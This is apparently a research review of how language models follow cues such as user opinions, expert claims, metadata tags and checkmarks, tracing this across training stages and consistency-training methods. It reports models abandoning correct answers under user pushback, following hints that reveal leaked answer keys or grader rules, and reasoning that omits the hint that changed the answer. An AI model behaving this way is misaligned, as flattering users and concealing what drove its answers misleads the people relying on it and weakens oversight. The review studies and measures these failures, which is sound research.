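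Even with the friend prompt, the model agreed with false claims about settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, less than 6% of the time. Buchan then steered the model with a direction that separates agreement from disagreement. Agreement on the seven topics and agreement with established facts had both started above 90%, but steering cut the first by 89% and the second by only 14%. Agreement on matters of taste thus seems much easier to change, and a prompt that affects it may have little effect on factual answers.

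### Personal and impersonal hints in reasoning models

Researchers who study models that reason before answering usually call cues *hints*. Many use versions of six types of hint from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Three later studies compare personal with impersonal hints: *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), and *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026). These three studies use the same names for different prompts, so their results are not directly comparable.

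- **Sycophancy:** Young cites a Stanford professor, Mirtaheri and Belkin an unnamed expert, and Mehta "a user who is usually correct". None of these is an opinion that the current user states in the first person.
- **Metadata:** All three studies put the hinted letter in a tag that presents it as the correct or verified answer.
- **Consistency:** Mirtaheri and Belkin plant an earlier reply in which the model gives the hinted letter. Young only tells the model that it chose this letter in a previous conversation.
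- **Visual pattern:** In the 2025 paper, a symbol such as ■ or ✓ marks answers. Young instead reorders the options so that the hinted one comes first, so this test contains no mark at all.

The other two types in the 2025 paper are a hint about how a grader will score the answer and a hint that reveals an answer obtained without permission.

Mehta ran 110 trials for each of seven hints, all of which pointed to wrong answers. The table shows how often models chose the hinted option and how often their reasoning mentioned the hint.

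| Hint | Followed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A user who is usually correct | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| A textbook | 40.9% | 71.8% |
| A metadata tag | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| A domain expert | 14.5% | 56.4% |
| A "high confidence" label | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| 87% of respondents | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| A system message | 8.2% | 39.1% |

Whether a hint comes from a person is a poor guide to how often models follow it. Models followed the usually correct user about three times as often as the metadata tag, but they followed a domain expert no more often than the tag, and the majority even less often. They followed a textbook almost as often as the user. The gap between the user and the tag is therefore not strong evidence for deference.

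The phrase "usually correct" could influence answers more than the word "user", because no other hint states a track record. A model that weighs evidence might therefore also follow this hint most often. Mehta's percentages aren't flip rates. Mehta also didn't match the questions across conditions, so some hints may have come with harder questions.

Young tested twelve open reasoning models on the same 498 questions with each hint, or 5,976 runs per hint. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of runs in which a model switched from another answer to the hinted wrong one. The first answer could also have been wrong, so these figures aren't flip rates.

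| Hint | Answers that moved to the hinted option |
|---|---|
| An answer key that someone accessed without permission | 54% |
| The key that an automated grader uses | 47% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 34% |
| An answer key in a metadata tag | 26% |
| A claim that the model chose this answer before | 11% |
| Reordered options | 3% |

(The paper's text ranks the professor above the grader, but these counts put the grader higher.)

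As in Mehta's results, the person had more influence than the metadata tag. But the two most effective hints rely on an answer key and don't express anyone's opinion. They are not ambient cues either, because the key's contents are stated explicitly in the prompt.

The grader hint and the metadata hint imply much the same thing, that an answer key gives this option, but the grader hint moved nearly twice as many answers. The gap between them was 22 percentage points, compared with 8 between the professor and the tag. One likely reason is that the grader hint is a full sentence. The professor's advantage over the tag could have the same cause.

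The effect of consistency hints can depend heavily on their format. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that a planted reply changed more answers than an expert's opinion or a metadata tag. In Young's study, a sentence about an earlier answer was one of the weakest hints. The studies used different models, and the planted reply also came with a request to explain it, which gives a model a further reason to keep the answer.

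All three studies found that a person's opinion influenced models more than a metadata tag did, although Nguyen and colleagues found that metadata lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy more than a professor's opinion did. None of these comparisons matches the hints for strength or wording. A fairer test would change only the subject of the sentence, as in "A professor indicates that the answer is B", "The answer key indicates that the answer is B" and "A random number generator indicates that the answer is B".

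### Which hints models mention

Mehta concludes that hints appealing to the user's preferences are especially dangerous because models follow them most and report them least. But in the table, models reported three impersonal hints even less often. The rates for the usually correct user (43.6%) and the metadata tag (40.0%) are too close to distinguish with 110 trials each.

Similar rates don't show that the hints work the same way. A model could report two different causes equally often, or report one cause more often when it comes from a person. Mehta's rates also include trials where the model ignored the hint, and they depend on a search for keywords such as "expert", "believes" and "metadata".

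Young used two methods to count how often models acknowledged the cue in cases where the answer had moved to the hinted option. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged these cases, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% for the professor and 69.9% for the metadata. A keyword search, followed by a panel of language models for unclear cases, gave the opposite order, with 97.3% for the professor and 60.4% for the metadata.

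The keyword search counts any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Models evidently often mention the professor without citing the opinion as the reason for their answer. If a comparison used only one method, the choice of method could therefore change which influence models appear to disclose less often.

Young suggests that models are reluctant to admit to social pressure. Claude judged that the models acknowledged the claimed earlier answer least often (35.5%) and the two answer-key hints most often (77.7% and 79.4%). But those two hints involve a grading loophole or stolen information, which a model might comment on regardless of how it reached its answer.

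The wording of the hints probably also affects how often models acknowledge them overall. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints that had influenced it in the 2025 paper and 74.8% in Young's study, which used more explicit hints. However, the studies also used different judging methods and possibly different versions of the model.

### Probes for hint-driven answers

A probe could test more directly whether different hints produce the same internal signal. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using expert opinions, planted answers and metadata. They compared each answer with the one the model gave without a hint and distinguished three outcomes:

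- *Motivated:* the model switches to the hinted option.
- *Resistant:* the model keeps its original answer, which differs from the hint.
- *Aligned:* the hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway.

The researchers excluded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, their probes separated motivated cases from the other two kinds with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, so the hint's effect is partly predictable from the start. The reasoning may also matter, as Feng and colleagues found that a model's preference for the cued answer can grow or shrink as it reasons.

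Other probes predicted the hinted letter. At the end of the reasoning, their accuracy exceeded 86% in Qwen and Gemma for every hint type and benchmark. Accuracy was lower in Llama but still well above chance. When the hint was an expert opinion on an MMLU question, accuracy at one layer of Qwen began at 99%, fell towards the chance level of 25% midway through the reasoning and rose to 95% at the end.

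Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer. However, the probes also identified the hinted letter when the model didn't follow the hint, so the letter can be present in the activations without determining the answer.

The most useful test for our question would be to train a probe on expert opinions and apply it to metadata. The study's main results don't include this test. They give separate scores for each hint type, and similar scores could come from entirely different signals. The closest available evidence is in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations*, where probes for direct answers transferred well between a user's opinion and three other cues in Qwen but hardly at all in Llama.

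Successful transfer could also be misleading. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option, including the correct one. When a model knows the answer, aligned cases have a correct hint and motivated cases have a wrong one. A probe could therefore separate the two by detecting whether the hinted option is correct. Such a probe would transfer between professors and metadata tags even if completely different heads made the model follow them.

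A better test would use only wrong hints, on questions the model answers correctly without a hint, and would compare flips with resisted hints where the model's original confidence was similar. If a probe trained on flips caused by the professor's hint still predicted flips caused by the metadata tag, it would have to be detecting something common to both.

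## Does assistant training create the deference?

If models learn to defer during assistant training, a base model should resist a user's opinion but still shift towards an option that the prompt repeats or emphasises. A study from July 2026 seemed to show that most base models resist nearly every kind of cue, including impersonal ones. Later experiments traced much of this resistance to the prompt format.

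Tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Some developers add a final stage of reinforcement learning. For Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, the open model families in several of these studies, that stage rewards answers that a program can check rather than answers that please a rater.

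### Base models in chat format

In the July study *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations*, Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as their tuned versions. The tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped on about 5,950 prompts and the base model on 11. In Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the base model had 1% to 4% as many flips as the tuned version. Only Qwen-2.5-7B flipped more before tuning, with 5,580 flips compared with about 3,680 after. This may be partly because earlier Qwen assistants had filtered and written some of its pretraining data.

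A base model's activations might encode a cue even if the cue doesn't change its answer. To check, the researchers ran base models on prompts where the tuned model had either changed its answer or kept it, and measured how well a direction in the base model's activations separated the two groups. Since the questions with changed answers may be harder, they repeated the measurement without the cues and subtracted that result from the first.

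The suggested answer improved the separation by 0.17 AUROC, compared with an average of 0.03 for five other cues and 0.04 for the black square. The user's opinion therefore produced the largest improvement, which is the reverse of what we would expect if pretraining produced only priming. But the test uses labels from the tuned model, so it would miss a cue that affects the base model on different questions.

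*Many Biases, One Circuit*, an October paper by three of the same researchers, explains the low flip counts differently. Chat prompts wrap each message in markers that show who is speaking, and these markers are rare in base models' training data. In this format, four of six base models answered 11% to 16% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that gives the same letter for almost every question will sometimes be right, but its answers won't flip.

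The table shows flip rates on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly, with four cue types combined.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
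| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In plain text, every base model flips often, and tuning significantly lowers the rate in four of the six. The increase in OLMo-2 is no longer significant when the researchers score written answers instead of letter probabilities. Some of the chat figures are based on fewer than 40 questions. The two Qwen base models handle chat format better than the others, which probably helps explain why Qwen stood out in July.

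These rates combine opinions with distractor facts, planted answers and wrong examples, so we can't tell from them whether base models respond to a person's view in particular.

### How far a cue moves the answer

Flip rates also depend on how firmly a model holds its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated firmness from influence in 13 checkpoints from five training lineages:

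lead = ln p(right answer) − ln p(cued answer)

push = lead without the cue − lead with the cue

A cue can change the model's answer only if its push toward the cued option is at least as large as the original answer's lead over that option. If nitrogen leads oxygen by 1 in a base model and the user's opinion pushes toward oxygen by 2, the model switches to oxygen. If nitrogen leads by 6 in the tuned version and the opinion pushes by 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the opinion influenced it more. Tuning multiplied the typical lead over the next-best option by 2 to 20, so a lower flip rate after tuning doesn't show that cues have lost influence.

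The study also controls well for priming with a sentence that mentions an option without recommending it ("One of the listed options is B"). In every model, base or tuned, this sentence had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B, and sometimes the full effect. Priming by mention therefore accounts for a large part of the effect of the professor's statement, and it comes from pretraining.

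Base models' answers also depend somewhat on the source. On general-knowledge questions, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion shifted them about 1 unit further toward the cued answer than the mention did, which multiplies the odds of that answer by roughly 3. A stranger who is nearly always wrong had about the same effect as the mention. After tuning, the extra shift from the professor and the user grew to between 2 and 4 units in OLMo-2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. It hardly changed in the final assistants built on Llama-3.1-8B.

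The extra influence could be deference or a reasonable use of evidence. In both base and tuned models, a user who insisted on an answer generally had more influence than a professor who simply stated it. That is hard to explain as a reasonable use of evidence, because insistence is poor evidence. It is also hard to explain as deference, because base models show it without having been trained to please users. They may have learned from ordinary text that people often give way to someone who insists.

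### Two hundred ordinary examples

If tuning had built cue-following into the reader and writer heads, restoring their base-model weights should weaken it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query weights, which affect where a head attends, and output weights, which control what it adds to the residual stream, into the tuned model's heads. With the base weights, the fine-tuned Tulu-3-8B chose the cued option on 81% to 82% of test prompts, compared with 80% before. Gemma-2-2B changed just as little.

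To check that copying can affect behaviour, the researchers copied the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned Tulu model into its base model, which raised the share of cued answers from 21% to 90%. The copied heads still receive input from tuned layers, however, so copying them rules out only a change in their own weights as the cause.

The researchers made the Llama-3.1-8B base model follow cues in chat format by training it on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained cues. The tuned model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, more often than the Tulu model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads they had already found in Llama's own assistant version reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips.

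Even 200 coding examples raised the share to between 81% and 91%. Code is unlikely to teach a model that users like agreement, so the increase looks more like the result of learning to answer questions in a chat. But each example also shows an assistant doing what a user asked, so the model may have picked up a general habit of compliance.

Eight ordinary dialogue turns placed before the question had a similar but weaker effect without any training. The table covers 383 prompts that the researchers selected before running any model.

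| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy without the cue | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 |
| Base, chat format, after eight dialogue turns | 25% | 0.14 |
| Base, chat format, after the same text without speaker roles | 14% | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned (Tulu-3), chat format | 56% | 0.47 |

The speaker roles affect how often the base model flips, even when accuracy is equal. On 41 prompts, drawn from only 11 questions, that the model answered correctly both with and without the roles, it flipped on 46% with them and on none without them. Deference could explain this if the roles create a user to agree with. But the roles may just help the model recognise that it should answer the question, since its accuracy also rises with them.

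The fine-tuned model is more susceptible to cues than the base model is in plain text, so tuning may strengthen the effect of cues as well as make the model follow them in a new format. The size of any strengthening is hard to estimate because the formats differ.

### An answer with no speaker

Chen and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B one attention head at a time. They worried that a base model might not connect "I" with a user, so they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" in both versions. The effects in the table are normalised logit differences after patching.

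| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both versions | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two versions | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The late heads, which retrieve the answer, barely changed between the base and tuned models. The early heads already existed in the base model, but their average effect more than doubled in the tuned model. This probably overstates the change, because the average covers the ten heads that are strongest in the tuned model, and picking the strongest heads tends to pick ones that happened to gain. Across all early heads, the slope between the two versions was 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. The prompt format also differed, with chat format for the tuned model and plain text for the base model.

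Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the heads that carry a stated opinion. But "The answer is (B)" attributes the answer to nobody, so a head that responds to it is not tracking a person's opinion. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the early heads that respond to this sentence are also among the ten that responded most to "I believe". If most are, the heads probably carry any answer the prompt asserts, and tuning has strengthened the response to assertions in general.

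Repetition is another possible explanation, because the check that ruled out induction heads covered only the tuned model. But Yao and colleagues found that a bare assertion nearly always pushed models further than a bare mention did, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

An experiment could separate these accounts by patching the same heads with three cues: "One of the listed options is B", "The answer is B" and "I think the answer is B". If tuning teaches deference to people, it should increase the heads' effect mainly for the third cue. Even if the heads respond similarly to all assertions, they might not respond that way to a checkmark, which asserts nothing in words.

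### The reinforcement learning stage

If later training rewarded deference, it should increase the effect of opinions more than that of other cues. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from the end of preference optimisation with the final checkpoints, after reinforcement learning. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, significantly in 11. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, whose weights hardly changed during reinforcement learning. The table breaks down the increase for two smaller models.

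| Cue type | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Planted earlier answer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Distractor fact | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Distractor argument | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Wrong few-shot example | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Black square | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Susceptibility to the standard opinions rose no more than susceptibility to wrong examples or distractor facts. The small change for Tulu may partly reflect a ceiling, since those opinions already shifted its answers nearly every time. On a separate set of mostly milder opinions, susceptibility rose by about 0.07 in both models. Because this training stage rewards checkable answers, a general increase in attention to the prompt is a more natural explanation than growing deference.

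An attention swap supports this explanation. The researchers ran the same prompts through both checkpoints and recorded each attention head's weight on each token. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose susceptibility is 0.40 before reinforcement learning and 0.50 after. If the earlier checkpoint reaches 0.47 with the later one's patterns, the swap has reproduced 70% of the increase.

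For suggested answers, swapping the six middle layers moved 61% to 73% of the difference, in both models and in both directions. Swapping random sets of six layers that contained no known reader or writer heads moved less than 30%. But in Tulu, swapping only the layer with the main writer also moved about two-thirds, so the change isn't confined to the six middle layers.

The same layers already affect susceptibility before tuning. When the researchers removed the Llama base model's attention to the cue in these layers, its susceptibility in plain text fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Multiplying that attention by four raised it to 0.23. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to increase the use of a route formed during pretraining. The route is not specific to opinions, since in Tulu the swap had a similar effect for the black square.

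### Giving way in conversation

The best evidence that training creates deference comes from conversations in which the user objects to the model's answer. Yao and colleagues had users reply to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Released assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and 6% to 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models already showed this tendency after supervised fine-tuning.

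When the user's reply was "I think the answer is B", tuned models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed the answer on only 12% to 52%. OLMo-2 switched every time even on the answers it had given with the highest confidence. A model weighing evidence would have switched less often when its confidence was higher. The opinion is closer to the final answer in the second turn, which could add to priming, but that doesn't explain why the bare objection also changes answers.

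In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) reach a different conclusion about base models. They planted an initial verdict on a moral question and then had the user disagree. In most of the 30 model lineages they followed, the model often abandoned the planted verdict before any assistant tuning. The rate at which models abandoned it changed by a median of 11 percentage points between base model and release, rising in some lineages and falling in others. A base model may give up a planted verdict more easily than an answer it chose itself, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

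Their results also show that "base model" can be a misleading label. At first, an opposing opinion made OLMo-3-7B abandon its verdict 24 percentage points more often. The effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers had added instruction examples to the late pretraining data. Such a base model has already had some assistant training, so its deference need not come from ordinary text.

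The effect of training also depends on the kind of deference. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning raised agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research from about 72% to between 80% and 92%. It also made advice more flattering, but it made the models less likely to abandon correct factual answers when a user argued against them. Opinion questions have no correct answer to infer from the user's view, so the increase in agreement fits deference better than the use of evidence.

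Preference optimisation, the stage researchers most often blame, had a mixed effect. It raised sycophancy in four of Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which used a different measure, found that it more than doubled sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B. Many of the preference pairs in that stage simply ranked a large model's reply above a small model's. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by a GPT model, so the increase does not require raters who reward agreement.

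Social pressure can also change the answers of models that haven't had assistant training. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested four model families with simulated disagreement from peers, and the base models gave in more often on average than the tuned ones. Assistant training seems to strengthen deference in some settings, especially when a user objects, but it doesn't create all of it.

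### Checkmarks and highlights during training

No study seems to have tracked how the effect of a checkmark, a highlight or bold type changes across the stages of training. The closest substitute is the black square, but its base-model data come from chat prompts that most base models can barely answer, and the plain-text comparison does not include it.

The intermediate checkpoints of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are public, so an experimenter could fill this gap by placing a checkmark beside one option and measuring how much it shifts the model's answers at every training stage. They could compare this shift with those caused by a bare mention and by the user's opinion. If the checkmark's effect stayed level while the opinion's extra effect grew, the two effects would have different training histories. If both grew at the same stage and the same attention swap transferred both increases, a shared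 mechanism would be more likely.

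## Does training against one cue protect against others?

If opinions and checkmarks shift a model's answers through the same mechanism, training it to resist opinions should also protect it against checkmarks. No study seems to have tested this with a highlight, a checkmark or bold type, but several have trained a model against one cue and measured its response to others, including the black square. The protection partly carried over, but a shared mechanism is only one possible reason.

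### Training on suggested answers

The earliest of these studies used bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced. For the atmosphere question, it works as follows:

1. The model answers the plain question, and the developer saves its reply, "C".
2. The developer adds a cue towards a randomly chosen option, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tuning makes the saved reply more likely on the cued prompt, by minimising −ln p(saved reply | cued prompt).

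The method needs no answer key. If the model had answered D to the plain question, the training would teach it to keep answering D.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 against only one cue, a suggested answer, which they worded in more than 60 ways and placed at varying positions in the prompt. Fine-tuning a model on its own replies could change its behaviour even without cues, so they also trained a *self-training control* on questions without cues and the model's replies to them. The table shows how many percentage points more often each version chose the wrong option when cued towards it than the original model did without a cue.

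| Cue type | Original | Self-training control | Trained on suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Planted earlier answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Distractor argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Wrong few-shot example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Distractor fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square | 52 | 34 | 21 |

The fall from 52 to 21 for the black square overstates the transfer from an opinion to a mark, because the control accounts for 18 of those 31 points even though its training data contained no cues. Training on opinions lowered the figures for the square and the suggested answer by 13 points more than the control did. In log-odds, this extra drop was about 0.79 for the suggested answer and 0.54 for the square, so the training was roughly two-thirds as effective against the square.

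Compared with the control, training protected least against the distractor argument and the planted answer, which both state an answer outright, and most against the wrong few-shot example. If training had taught the model to stop deferring to people, we would not expect it to protect more against the square and the distractor fact than against the planted answer or the distractor argument.

After training, the model's answers varied slightly more across paraphrases of a question, as did the control's, so it had not become insensitive to wording in general. However, its accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model may have learned to give less weight to what the user wrote, which would reduce the effect of many cues whether or not they share a cause.

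### Four methods on the same data

Later methods differ in what they keep constant between the cued and plain prompts:

- **Output matching** is the method above, which trains the model to write the same tokens.
- **Activation matching**, from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, makes the residual stream on the cued prompt resemble the one on the plain prompt.
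- **Attention matching**, from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, makes each head spread its attention over the question as it does without the cue.
- **Rate matching**, from Imran and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued option equally often with and without the cue.

In rate matching, each reply to the cued prompt receives the reward

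r = −(p − p₀)(y − p),

where p is the share of replies that give the cued option with the cue, p₀ is the share without it, and y is 1 if this reply gives the cued option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model chooses oxygen in 60% of replies after an opinion and in 10% without one. A reply of "oxygen" then receives −0.2, and any other reply receives +0.3.

Gupta and colleagues used all four methods to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with suggested answers. They then measured flip rates on new questions that contained either a suggested answer or one of five other cue types.

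| Model and training | Suggested answer | Average of five other cues | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 54.6% | 44.0% |
| Gemma, output matching | 11.6% | 42.1% | 29.2% |
| Gemma, activation matching | 24.1% | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 25.7% | 48.6% | 42.7% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% |
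| Llama, output matching | 35.0% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama, activation matching | 23.6% | 32.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama, attention matching | 27.4% | 34.8% | 23.8% |
| Llama, rate matching | 4.2% | 18.8% | 21.1% |

Every method reduced flips caused by the suggested answer, and all but output matching in Llama reduced the average for the other cues. The flip rate for the black square fell by a statistically significant amount in only three of the eight cases: output and rate matching in Gemma, and activation matching in Llama.

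The Llama figures for the square depend heavily on how replies are scored, because the model often answered the worked examples before the real question. Gupta and colleagues looked for its answer to the real question within such replies. The original flip rate would have been 6.5% if they had counted a bare list of answers as no answer, or 53.9% if they had dropped replies with no answer to the real question.

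The result is clearer for the distractor fact, which is also impersonal. Its flip rate fell by 59% to 96%, depending on the method and model. In seven of the eight cases, this was a larger proportional drop than for the suggested answer, and the same is true in log-odds. This matches Llama's directions, since the direction for the distractor fact is more similar to the one for the suggested answer than the direction for the square is.

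So the training evidently did more than reduce deference. But in the version that Imran and colleagues describe, the distractor fact comes before the question, where Gupta and colleagues also put every training cue. The shared position could therefore explain the strong transfer just as well as a shared mechanism could.

Output matching also increased flips from the distractor argument, from 74% to 82% in Gemma and from 51% to 74% in Llama. It reduced flips from the planted answer and the distractor fact in both models, but the increase hides some of this transfer in the averages.

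### Transfer without a shared cause

Part of the transfer in Gemma comes from a preference for one letter. After rate matching, the model answered D on 54% of plain questions. A model that favors D will rarely follow a cue to B, so its flip rate will fall even if it has learned nothing about cues. Gupta and colleagues therefore shifted the original model's letter frequencies to match. Compared with this shifted model, rate matching lowered the average flip rate for the other cues by 19 points and output matching lowered it by 16, so most of rate matching's advantage disappeared. In Llama, rate matching still had a clear advantage.

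The self-training control also had different effects here than in GPT-3.5. In Gemma, it reduced flips from the suggested answer by two-thirds as much as output matching did, but it did not reduce the average for the other cues. In Llama, it increased flips from the suggested answer and, on average, from the other cues. A study without such a control could mistake a side effect of fine-tuning for transfer between cues, or miss transfer that the side effect cancelled out.

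Training can carry over between seemingly unrelated problems. Gautam and colleagues used output matching to train Gemma-3-27B against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safeguards. This reduced the effect of users' opinions by 58%, although the training data contained no opinions. Fine-tuning alone may account for some of the reduction, but the model may also have learned to discount any text wrapped around a request. If so, protection against both opinions and checkmarks would not show that the two cues work through the same heads.

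The phrase "held-out" can also make transfer look stronger than it is. Gautam and colleagues report that, on a held-out test, attention matching removed about 98% of the effect of opinions. According to Gupta and colleagues, that test used new questions but kept the cue wordings from training, so it did not measure transfer to other types of cue.

### Training against an argument

Imran and colleagues trained on the distractor argument instead of an opinion and tested five other cues, including the suggested answer and the black square. The models reasoned before answering. In Llama-3.1-8B, output matching and rate matching reduced the average effect of the other cues by similar amounts. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, only rate matching reduced it. Output matching did not, mainly because it made the model follow planted answers more often.

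The size of this transfer is uncertain. In the logs that Imran and colleagues released for one Llama run, rate matching lowered the share of answers that switched to the argument's option from 65% to about 14%. For the other cues, the share was 32% after training, compared with the 42% that Gupta and colleagues measured in the untrained model. Gupta and colleagues repeated the training and got 36% for the argument and 38% for the other cues in one run, and 35% and 31% in a second. These figures are not flip rates, because they cover all questions, most of which the model can't answer correctly.

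Output matching also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, even when the cue was absent from training. But in GPT-OSS-20B, cues absent from training still changed answers about as often as before.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues also tested cues that give the right answer, using questions that the model gets wrong without help. Before training, Llama followed a correct cue on 66% of these questions and a wrong cue on 57%. After activation matching, these rates fell to 18% and 15%. Across all methods and both models, the drop for correct cues was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

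This follows from the training objective, which a model can satisfy perfectly by ignoring the cue. Gemma's saved replies also disagreed with 144 of the 239 training cues that named the right answer.

However, the test is demanding, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for trusting one cue more than the other when both have the same wording. Using cues from sources with different track records would show more directly whether a trained model still uses evidence reasonably.

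Two changes to the saved replies did not help. One shifted the replies towards the cued option as though the cue were usually right, and the other corrected them using the answer key. In Gemma, both changes preserved more of the benefit of correct cues but left more of the harm from wrong ones. In Llama, neither change clearly reduced the harm.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers may work better. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on prompts that included claims about what most people choose. The claims were right half the time, and the training rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it for following wrong claims. Before training, a right claim raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 7. After training, a right claim still raised accuracy by about 7 points, but a wrong one lowered it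 by only 1. The test had 432 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise.

The same training also seemed to protect the model from irrelevant information. When such information favoured the wrong option, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 41% to 80%, compared with a rise from 69% to 73% for false claims of authority. If the training had only reduced social deference, the larger gain should have been for authority claims. But the position of the cues may also explain the difference, because the irrelevant information came after the options, like the claims used in training, whereas the authority claims appeared inside the question. The baseline for irrelevant information is also almost identical in the validation and test results, although these use different questions, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

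### Protection fades after the options

A cue's position affects how well training transfers, even when the cue itself stays the same. Gupta and colleagues put suggested answers at four places in the prompt and measured the share of flips that training eliminated. All the training cues had come before the question. The table shows the results for Llama. A negative number means that training increased flips.

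| Method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Activation matching | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Attention matching | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Rate matching | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Among combinations of wording and position that had been about equally effective before training, activation matching eliminated 82% of flips when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. The greater average strength of cues after the options therefore doesn't explain this difference.

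A likely reason is that an opinion can alter only the vectors at later tokens. Activation matching trains the model to keep the vectors at the question and options stable when an opinion comes before them. An opinion that comes after the options can't alter those vectors, so it affects the answer position by another route, which the training barely changed.

So a model trained to resist a cue can still fail to resist it when the cue appears in a different position. If training on opinions protected a model only weakly against a checkmark, that would be poor evidence that the two cues have separate causes, unless the opinions had appeared in the same place as the checkmark. A checkmark sits inside the list of options, which is not one of the four tested positions.

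How far protection spreads depends on how the developer trains the model, as well as on which mechanisms the cues share. When Gupta and colleagues put training cues at all four positions, output matching eliminated 55% of Llama's flips from cues at the end of the prompt, but only 38% from cues before the question. In Gemma, they also tried a version of output matching that trained only on the replies, whereas the standard version also trains the model to predict the prompt. The replies-only version left out the general instruction data and used a higher learning rate. It lowered the average flip rate for the five other cues to 19.3%, compared with 42.1% for the standard version, even though every training cue still came first.

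### The circuit after training

The reader and writer heads still accounted for most of the remaining flips. Replacing their outputs with those from the plain prompt corrected 60% to 91% of these flips, depending on the method and model. The same patch corrected 82% of flips in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama. Patching random heads corrected at most 12%.

This shows that training did not replace the circuit. But it is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it seems, because two of the three heads patched in Llama are in the answer retrieval layers.

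Gupta and colleagues tested where the training had acted by copying the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For activation and attention matching in Llama, each of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 70% to 73% of the trained model's improvement on its own. The circuit's own layers reproduced 11% to 14%, and the layers after it 7% to 8%. The figures don't add up to 100% because the blocks can overlap in what they reproduce. This test can't locate the effect of rate matching, which also changed weights outside the attention heads.

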